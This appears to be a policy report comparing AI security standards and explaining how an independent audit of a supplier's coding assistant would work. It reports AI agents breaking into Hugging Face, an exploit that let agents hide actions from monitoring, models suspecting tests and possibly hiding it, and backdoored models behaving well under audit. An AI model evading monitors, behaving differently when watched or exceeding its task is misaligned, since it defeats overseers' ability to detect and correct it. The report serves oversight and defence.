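NIST drafts its own documents and consults the public, but outsiders don't vote on the text. Its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, shows how long this can take. According to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025), NIST released a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop that April and received contributions from more than 6,500 people. In December, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, and the public had 45 days to comment. NIST planned to release an "initial public draft" in 2026. In mid-November 2026, 21 months after the concept paper, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

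The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the term a US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST is not a regulator, and the law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the profile as voluntary for most organisations. However, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use the profile to judge whether a company's security was reasonable.

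At ETSI, a formal European standards body, a technical committee drafts the text and national standards organisations vote on whether it becomes a European Standard. The committee's AI security requirements first appeared as a technical specification in April 2025. The approval process for the European Standard, EN 304 223, ran from 8 September to 8 December. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

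Even a national standard binds a company only if a law or contract requires compliance. Estonia's edition of the ETSI standard lists no related directive or regulation, unlike the harmonised standards that support the EU AI Act.

Industry groups can move faster because they need no public consultation or national vote. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws on what member companies have published and on discussions with their security experts, who protect leading models. The Forum adds outside comments "where possible" but seeks consensus among its members, so it is unlikely to recommend something that one of them can't or won't do. It also says that its advice may not suit every firm.

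### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The ETSI standard is based mainly on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The April specification contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed points (ETSI, 2025).

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers who train on public data to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It recommends that they also record each page's address and the time of collection. ETSI explains that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records therefore help mainly with tracing an attack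 that has already succeeded.

Developers must also release hashes for model components that they make available to others. This helps a company that downloads a model, but it does little for the bank if its assistant runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier never hands over the weights.

ETSI recommends but doesn't require a log of changes to system prompts. A separate provision requires an audit trail of how the developer manages models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime. An auditor could reasonably conclude that this provision makes a log of prompt changes compulsory, while a developer could disagree by pointing to the word "should" in the recommendation. A log records changes without preventing them, and the standard doesn't require two people to approve a change.

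ETSI's standard requires developers and the firms that deploy models to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Its definition of such attacks includes specially crafted inputs that produce unintended outcomes, so it is broad enough to cover prompt injection and jailbreaks. This is the provision closest to requiring a tested result, but the standard sets no success rate, number of attempts or level of attacker skill. Developers must test every model for security before release and should use independent testers with relevant skills.

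The standard is more useful on how to divide the work. The bank would count as a "system operator", and also as a developer if it adapted the model. As an operator, it would have to test the assistant before using it, log what the assistant and its users do, and give the assistant only the permissions it needs. The developer would have to tell the bank about any threat it could not resolve. If David C is right about prompt injection, every developer of an agent should be warning its customers about it.

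ETSI has also published a companion specification, TS 104 216, which gives auditors a procedure for assessing whether a system conforms to the standard.

### NIST's vocabulary, overlays and work on agents

NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, contains no requirements. It gives standards writers a shared set of names for attacks and describes possible defences. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. One author works at the UK AI Security Institute. The new edition focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST (2026) says it is meant to inform later standards and practice guides.

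The draft Cyber AI Profile adds advice about AI to each desired outcome in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting an intrusion. It also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. In Goodwin Procter's example, a company should make sure that the relevant teams can assess an AI system's decisions and respond to its errors. This process would help a bank deal with a manipulated assistant only if someone noticed the manipulation.

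Control overlays should eventually be more specific. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

- generative assistants
- predictive models
- single agents
- groups of agents
- AI developers

The last of these matters most for leading AI companies, because it could cover their training data and weights.

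According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST planned to release a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026. That year ended on 30 September, but on 20 October the project's page still had only an annotated outline from January (NIST, 2026). The outline was written for predictive models, which classify or forecast, and not for chatbots or coding agents.

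NIST has moved faster on agents' identities. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control their access, which drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October it followed with ten design principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent should have its own identity, so that its actions don't look like those of the employee it works for. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a separate system should decide what it may do. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

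These measures are mostly technical and resemble the limits on deceived models that David C recommends. NIST comments that "guardrails alone are insufficient". It also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, so an organisation could not buy a product that satisfies all ten.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with agents that exceed their task without instruction from their operator or an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they fall outside the document's main definition.

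Guidance on responding to attacks is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guide and publish related guidance on training data, models, agents and suppliers. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The bank could therefore keep all the logs that ETSI requires and still lack the evidence to reconstruct an attack.

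### ISO certificates and industry checklists

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 is one for information security. Both require a company to have certain processes in place, and a company can be certified against either. ISO has also been developing ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. Because it is guidance, it would not by itself be a basis for certification.

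A company's certificate may not cover the systems it uses to build and run its AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body, treat ISO 27001 and 42001 reports as evidence that an independent assessment took place. They also tell the auditor to confirm that the assessment covered the training environment, the data pipelines and the servers that run the model. The bank should ask its supplier whether its certificates cover these systems, since a company might have certified only its offices and customer database.

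The guidelines also turn some vague controls into specific checks. One control requires a company to define and implement a secure development process. To assess it, the auditor verifies that the company signs model weights and validates them before deployment. Another requires the company to filter or block hostile inputs, and the auditor looks for regular attack exercises and evidence that the results led to improvements. The Alliance asks for independent assessments at least once a year.

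Other industry groups have adapted general checklists. Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* reports that in April 2026 the Center for Internet Security and two security vendors released guides for language models, agents and the connections between agents and tools.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice is closer to traditional security. Its most relevant control against manipulation is "quorum-based access," which requires at least two privileged administrators to cooperate on a critical task. The Forum also encourages members to follow existing standards and consider independent audits even when no rule requires them.

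### Coverage of the four points of entry

In the table, "required" means that a company must do something to claim that it follows the text, though adopting the text is voluntary. For the Cloud Security Alliance, the table covers only the controls on application and interface security, and "recommended" marks checks that appear in the advice to auditors but not in the control itself.

| Point of entry | ETSI EN 304 223 | Cloud Security Alliance | Frontier Model Forum |
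|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Required: records of public sources, checks on data. Recommended: records of fine-tuning sources | Recommended: tests for poisoning | Absent |
| Weights, code and system prompts | Required: version control, hashes for shared components. Recommended: log of prompt changes | Recommended: signed weights, validated before deployment | Recommended: minimal access, two-person control, backups |
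| Text the model reads | Required: limited permissions, resistance to attack | Required: input filtering, boundaries for agents | Absent, apart from general advice on minimal access |
| Users' requests | Required: resistance to attack, controls on access through an API | Required: input and output filtering | Absent |

NIST's taxonomy sets no requirements, so its entries in a table of requirements would all be blank. The overlay for developers does not exist yet. ISO 27001 and 42001 are hard to place in such a table because what they require for a model depends on the certificate's scope and the risks the company has identified.

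The Forum's brief has gaps partly because it was the first in a planned series and started with the basics. It also refers readers to NIST's guidance on secure development for generative AI. Still, a company could follow all of the brief's own advice without doing anything specific about poisoned data or prompt injection.

The gaps in ETSI's column matter more because ETSI covers all four rows. Its strictest rule on source records applies to public data. Draganov and colleagues showed that a supplier could plant a preference through fine-tuning data that looked harmless, but ETSI only recommends recording where such data came from. ETSI also requires checks on data without specifying how well they must work, so a filter that missed half the poisoned documents could comply.

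ETSI mentions system prompts but asks only for records, while the Forum recommends two-person control without mentioning prompts. A company would have to combine the two to prevent the kind of change that made Grok talk about South Africa.

None of the standards in the table sets a numerical threshold that a model must meet for resistance to prompt injection or jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish results for their own models, but an auditor using these standards would have no threshold to compare them with.

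### A scale for integrity

Banerjee and Aarne claim that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework, with nothing comparable to map the threats, define levels of security or give concrete advice on defence.

The first part was too strong when they wrote it, because the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy already classified poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection by the attacker's aims and access. The taxonomy gives less detail on who would carry out these attacks and with what resources, which is the strongest part of RAND's report.

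The third part is also partly out of date. ETSI's standard and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines contain concrete measures against tampering. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further but addresses only the most capable attackers.

Banerjee and Aarne are still right about levels. ETSI sets one baseline for everyone, from a small firm adapting an open model to a company training the most advanced systems. The priorities in NIST's draft profile help organisations plan their work but don't correspond to stronger or weaker attackers. The SL5 draft describes the top level of a scale, but nobody has written the lower levels for integrity.

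Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write those steps as part of a voluntary standard that also covers theft. Its first level would protect against attacks by about ten experienced people with up to $1 million. The second would protect against attacks by about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the third against the billion-dollar state operations that the SL5 draft also assumes. NIST would start with the first level and postpone the third until the technology is ready.

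Their standard would also let users verify which model and system prompt they are using, which would fill the gap that ETSI leaves for hosted models. The bank could check, without receiving the weights, that its assistant was running the approved version, and it could detect a secret change to the prompt.

A scale based on the attacker's resources suits the replacement of a model's weights better than it suits prompt injection. Replacing weights on a well-defended server takes money and skill, so it makes sense to rate the defences by how much of each an attacker would need. Prompt injection may take only an email, and a level designed to stop criminal syndicates would mean little if an amateur could copy a working attack from the internet. For attacks through the text a model reads, it would be more informative to rank systems by the damage a deceived model could do.

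Poisoning is somewhere between the two. A lone researcher can put text in a public repository, but reliably getting it past a secret filter may take a spy inside the company. A single integrity rating could therefore hide a serious weakness, so separate ratings for each point of entry would be more useful to a buyer.

### Fixed measures or tested results

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do. The Forum's brief, for example, recommends strong encryption for stored weights, such as AES-256. The company knows exactly what it has to buy or build, and an auditor can quickly check whether it has done so. Two auditors should also reach the same conclusion, which helps if a contract depends on the audit.

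The usual objection is that such rules age quickly, and ETSI's reference list gives this some support. The version published in December 2025 cites a 2023 beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although a newer edition of the taxonomy was already available. These references are only background reading, but a required list of attacks or filters would also go out of date. The ETSI standard took about 17 months to get from the first specification to the deadline for national adoption. Attackers could learn to avoid a named filter long before the next edition.

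Prescriptive rules can also encourage companies to do only the listed work. For example, a developer might sign every checkpoint of a model without checking whether the model has been poisoned.

Outcome rules let companies choose their method. A company could meet ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks with better training, a system such as CaMeL, or something nobody has invented yet. But it is hard to judge whether a company has met the requirement. All 13 models in Gray Swan's public competition failed at least once, so no current agent complies if the requirement is read literally. A looser reading would pass almost any company that has made an effort.

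A numerical threshold makes a standard easier to check, and FAR.AI's standard has one. But developers can prepare for a fixed set of attacks, so the test becomes outdated much as a list of required defences would. The test is still easier to update than such a list, because whoever maintains it can replace the attacks without telling companies to rebuild their systems.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports securing AI through continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is a reason to distrust a certificate based on a single test, but it doesn't establish how often to repeat the test or what failure rate to accept. Those depend on what the model is allowed to do.

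Many existing texts rely on process rules, under which a company assesses its risks and acts on the results. These rules last longest because they don't name a method or a score, but they also let the company decide much of the level of protection. ETSI lets system operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. Two banks could both comply, with equally careful paperwork, and still have very different protection.

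The best type of rule depends on the point of entry. Prescriptive rules suit the protection of weights, code and system prompts, because hashes, signatures and two-person approval have changed little in years and work however capable the model is. They also suit an agent's permissions, which an auditor can test without a list of attacks.

A standard has to require test results showing how well a model resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and the attacks used in those tests have to be revised often. No available test for poisoned data is good enough to rely on, so for now a standard has to require records and access controls, along with whatever scanning methods work best at the time.

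ETSI's documents could accommodate this. The European Standard could keep the lasting requirements, including a duty to pass a current test, and the companion specification on conformity could list the attacks and thresholds. ETSI's technical committee could revise that specification without another vote by national bodies. The committee would still need people who know the latest attacks, and many of them work for the companies whose models would have to pass the test.

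## How an independent security audit is done

A standard protects the bank only if someone checks that the supplier follows it. Suppose the supplier says nobody acting alone can change the system prompt or weights of the deployed coding assistant. The bank can't see the supplier's servers, so it wants an independent auditor to test the claim. This audit is hypothetical, but its steps draw on the workflow that Brundage and colleagues propose and on the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors.

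### Scope and criteria

The auditor and the supplier first sign a contract that sets out what the audit covers. Developers usually run many versions of a model at once, including previews, models adapted for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions, so an audit of the "deployed" model might cover only the supplier's main product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of the best-behaved version can mislead people about the others. The bank therefore needs the contract to name the version it uses. The contract should also cover the rules that route requests between models, because someone who can redirect the bank's requests to a different model doesn't need to change the approved weights.

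An audit with a narrow scope can leave out the most important question. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent review by three researchers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the review does not explain how the agents' behaviour arose in training, because the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded that question.

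The auditor then sets the criteria, preferably before seeing any evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that the field has no accepted set that is detailed enough, so auditors have to draw on laws, standards and the company's own commitments. For this claim, the criteria might be that two different people approve each change before it takes effect, that both approvals refer to the hash of the new file or prompt, and that the servers reject any change without those approvals. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for the supplier to pass off an unapproved change as an emergency exception. If the supplier does allow one engineer to make emergency changes alone, its claim is false as worded.

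### Interviews and records

The auditor reads the supplier's policy and then asks staff how changes happen in practice. An engineer who handles outages at night might mention a shared administrator account that the policy leaves out. Interviewing several teams makes such gaps easier to find, since the person who wrote the policy may not know about them.

An auditor needs a complete list of records before sampling any of them. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain an inventory of models and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The same method works for a list of changes to prompts or weights.

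Suppose the supplier's log lists 2,000 changes over a year. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds two valid approvals for each. If 5% of all the logged changes had broken the two-approval rule, each pick would have had a 95% chance of following it, and the chance of all 59 following it would have been 0.95 to the power 59, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the logged changes broke the rule.

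With a 5% limit, 100 of the 2,000 changes could still lack proper approval, and an attacker needs only one. If exactly one change was malicious, a sample of 59 would include it about 3% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean records. The auditor should use a computer to check the approvals on all 2,000 entries and use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the second person read the change before approving it.

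The calculation also assumes that every change is in the log. A change that bypasses the log can't be sampled, and even checking every entry would miss it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar weakness in a system that monitors agents rather than changes to prompts. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who sampled only the system's records would have missed any actions hidden this way.

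The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing live hashes with the approved ones at random times on randomly chosen servers. Someone could still make a change and reverse it between checks, so frequent automatic comparisons are better than a few visits.

### Configuration checks and attack exercises

Even a perfect record of past changes doesn't show what one person could do. The auditor therefore reads the access rules on the servers, lists everyone who can alter them, and watches an engineer try to load a prompt with only one approval. If the server refuses, that is good evidence that this route is blocked, but the auditor has to repeat the test for others, such as restoring an old backup or using the cloud administrator's account. If one person can switch off the approval rule, that person can in effect change the prompt alone, and the claim is false even if nobody has ever done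 it.

Testers then simulate an attack, after agreeing which systems they may touch and when they must stop. They start with an ordinary engineer's login, as if they had stolen it, and try to change a harmless word in the prompt of a test copy of the service. Unlike someone working through a checklist, they can combine small weaknesses, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent.

### Findings, repair and retest

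Suppose the testers find that the emergency account can replace the prompt without a second approval. The auditor drafts a finding that describes the weakness, the evidence, its seriousness and a possible repair. The supplier can correct factual errors and provide evidence that the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the supplier's objections and the auditor's response. They say that if the supplier refuses without a good reason to hand over the account's logs, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

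The Cloud Security Alliance expects a corrective plan for each finding, approved by the people responsible. In this case, the supplier might require two people to unlock the account. The auditor then repeats the original attack and tries similar ones, in case the fix blocks only the route the testers used.

Companies and auditors can easily skip the retest. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October.

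If the repair works, the supplier's claim was false when the audit began but true when it ended. The report should include both findings, because the bank may want to review code that the assistant wrote in the meantime.

### Why the model's answers are not enough

An auditor who checks approvals still won't know whether the approved weights contain a backdoor. The auditor could test the model, but would need a huge number of prompts. If one test prompt in a million contains the backdoor's trigger, a test of 100,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts. If customers' requests contained the trigger equally often, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

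Even 3 million prompts may be far too few, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can make it a phrase nobody would write by accident. The auditor also has to recognise the bad answer, and a subtle security hole can look like an ordinary mistake. Backdoor scanners can do better than random questions, but they detect only some kinds of backdoor.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports that several recent models have speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding such suspicions. A model with a backdoor might therefore behave well whenever it recognised an audit.

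Auditors have to examine how a model was made as well as the answers it gives. They need to know where the data came from, who could change the training code, and whether signed checkpoints connect the final weights to a recorded training run. If an insider replaced part of a dataset halfway through training, auditors might find evidence of it in the storage logs even if millions of test answers looked normal.

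Apollo has proposed that outsiders review whole training runs. As MINT Research describes the proposal, assessors would have three levels of access. They would test intermediate checkpoints, then inspect the training data and the model's practice attempts, and finally review what the developer decided during the run and how it responded to warning signs. Because the review would happen during training, Apollo does not expect it to delay a release.

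Apollo worries that a model might develop hidden aims during training that might no longer be visible in the final version. Comparing checkpoints could also help investigators trace planted behaviour. If a suspicious behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, they can focus on the data used between them. But poisoned data can still pass every process check, so the auditor also has to test the model.

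### Four checks that resemble this audit

The bank's supplier may offer a SOC 2 Type II report, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. WitnessAI (2025), a security vendor announcing that it had passed, says that such a report covers a company's controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and whether those controls work over time. If the report covered the supplier's deployment system, it could support the claim about two-person approval. Like an ISO 27001 certificate, the report is about the company's controls and not its models, so "processing integrity" does not guarantee that a model hasn't been manipulated.

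A penetration test is an attack exercise without most of the surrounding audit. Testers who get in prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a foreign intelligence service may have more skill and time than the testers. Brundage and colleagues also note that imitating stronger attackers is harder and more expensive. The bank also couldn't learn from a penetration test this week whether staff followed the approval rule last March.

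A model evaluation measures what a model does under test. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through an API, which lets outside software query the model. METR could use the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. Evaluators with this kind of access can find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, but not who could edit the system prompt afterwards. Those who work through an API may not even know whether the company has changed the model during the test, a problem Brundage and colleagues list among the practical obstacles.

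Internal audit has the opposite strengths to an outside audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* as a function inside the company that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to information. The supplier's internal auditors could check the approval log every week and would be more likely than an outside auditor to hear about the emergency account. They could also examine unreleased models that the company uses internally.

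The bank would still be relying on the supplier's own employees, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough on its own. They cite Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management. Those employees were not internal auditors, but they had a similar conflict of interest. An outside auditor could still save time by using the internal team's work, after repeating enough of it to check its reliability.

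### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The levels don't rate the company's security, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's protection was terrible.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Advised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
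| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its raw reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | All developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, sample logs, safety documents, interviews across teams | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
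| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights, training data, any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Pilots at leading companies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The access for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware testing and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Later pilots, and possibly checks on international agreements |

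At AAL-1, the bank's auditor would read the supplier's policy and largely trust the supplier's claim that its servers enforced the policy. The audit described above is closer to AAL-2. Its sample of 59 changes gives direct evidence of what staff did, but a supplier that kept a second log could still deceive the auditor. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should expose most such concealment. At AAL-4, the hardware would help prove which software and weights it was running.

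Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They suggest that the "most advanced" group might consist of companies that had released a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best one available. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

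They placed the best existing work at AAL-1, and Fortune (2026) also compared that level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went somewhat further in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

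The METR and Redwood review at OpenAI came closer to AAL-2, because the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. But each group sent only one person, and the two spent about three weeks on one monitoring system. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, their researchers may see model checkpoints, source code and training data.

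Some of this access goes beyond what AAL-2 requires, but OpenAI grants it according to the needs of each evaluation, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could examine any area of concern. The four projects are also about whether models and safeguards behave as intended, and as ITPro describes them, none is meant to test who can change a deployed prompt. Present practice therefore seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and little of it addresses the bank's question.

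### Keeping audit access from becoming a way in

An auditor with access to a developer's code, logs and weights is an attractive target for attackers. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through contractor access, which shows how a company can lose control through someone it trusts. If the bank's auditor could edit the system prompt, anyone who stole the auditor's login could edit it too, so the audit would add a new way to manipulate the model.

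Giving the auditor no permission to change the live service can avoid much of this risk. A company engineer can attempt the forbidden change while the auditor watches, and the attack team can work on a copy of the service after confirming that it has the same configuration. Read access is still dangerous because it can reveal how the data filters work. The auditor's unredacted report is also dangerous because it lists the company's weaknesses.

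OpenAI escorted METR's and Redwood's researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing sensitive information among auditors, so that no one person sees everything, and making auditors liable for breaches. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that deeper technical access improves an audit but increases the security risk. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then vary how much each person sees. But to support a public claim of independence, someone outside the company would still have to control the audit's conclusions.

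The auditor also has to keep the test questions from the company. AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Brundage, tested a way to do this with Google in the summer of 2026. MINT Research describes how the two used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that is designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Both sides approved the code that would run there. Google then loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI loaded its encrypted test prompts, without either seeing what the other had loaded. Only AVERI could decrypt the results.

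The arrangement still required some trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all of the proprietary code, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence of what the enclave was running. The model also fitted on one processor, whereas the largest models need many. According to the technical report on the pilot, the extra computation was under 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. An enclave can protect a test of the model's answers, but the bank's auditor would still need to interview people and inspect the approval system.

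### When the model changes every month

The Cloud Security Alliance calls for an assessment every year and after significant changes. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so around three could come out between annual audits. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a supplier that updated its assistant monthly would have replaced the tested version before the report was ready. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood reviewed it, so their findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

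Repeating the whole audit every month would be expensive and mostly wasteful, because some parts of a company change slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, as new jailbreaks appear, and findings about logging and access controls to last longer. Findings about who has authority to stop a release should last longest.

The bank could therefore ask for a thorough audit of the approval system once a year, with an extra review after an incident or a major change to the deployment software. Each new model would go through the attack tests again before release. Between audits, software would keep checking the hashes and alert the auditor to any mismatch.

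Brundage and colleagues want certificates to state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and to lapse or trigger a review when something important changes. The field has not agreed on which changes are important. If every change, however small, cancelled the certificate, a supplier with monthly updates would hardly ever have a valid one. But a rule that ignored small edits would not cover the change to Grok's prompt. It would be more practical to certify the release process for a year and require separate, signed test results for each version released.

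### What the public can see

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That statement matters because the company has an interest in leaving out embarrassing results.

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR also says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor should be free to say that a company removed material and whether that material would change the conclusion, even when the company needs the right to remove secrets.

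Some details need to stay private. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports on covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, getting usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO's published report withholds the prompts and methods and doesn't name the platforms in its detailed findings. It gives the public good reason to doubt the safeguards without teaching anyone how to defeat them. It doesn't help anyone choose the safest platform, and the GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare them.

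The bank's auditor could safely publish the audit dates, the versions covered, the criteria, any areas left out, the number and severity of findings, and which repairs passed a retest. The auditor could also publish the result for the 59 sampled changes, with a warning that it covers only logged changes. The auditor should keep the test prompts private so they can be reused, and withhold details of any attack that still works. Once the supplier has repaired the emergency account and the auditor has confirmed the repair, publishing a description of the flaw would help other developers look for the same mistake.

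## Whether auditors are independent and numerous enough

An audit of the bank's coding assistant needs people who can test servers and approval systems, and others who can look for a backdoor in a model. These people often work in different organisations. The auditors must also be free to tell the bank that its supplier has failed, even though the supplier controls their access and may pay their fees.

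### Who does the work now

Non-profit groups carry out many of the outside tests of leading models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. METR tests what models can do without human help, such as carrying out research, exploiting software flaws and copying themselves, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* SecureBio tests what models know about biology.

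AVERI mainly promotes auditing and studies how to do it. Brundage founded the institute after leaving OpenAI, where he had led policy research. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies, and METR says it does not accept money from that source.

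Commercial firms have more staff but often sell other services. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports, and security firms run penetration tests. Hiring a specialist can also be risky. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main government testers are CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both institutes as outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026), so it cannot insist on seeing a company's approval logs.

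CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked because its team combined cybersecurity skills with knowledge of AI agents. Most other assessors concentrate on one or the other. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three assessments, which cover whether a developer's models misbehave, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. None covers an outsider tampering with the weights. An accounting firm could find the shared administrator account at the bank's supplier but would probably not know how to search a model for a secret loyalty.

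Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover the missing skills. For the coding assistant, a security firm could check who can change the system prompt while an AI evaluator examines the weights. One of them would have to be responsible for checks that neither job covers, such as confirming that the model the evaluator tested is the one on the supplier's servers.

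### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The fullest account is thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
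| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks for rewards | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
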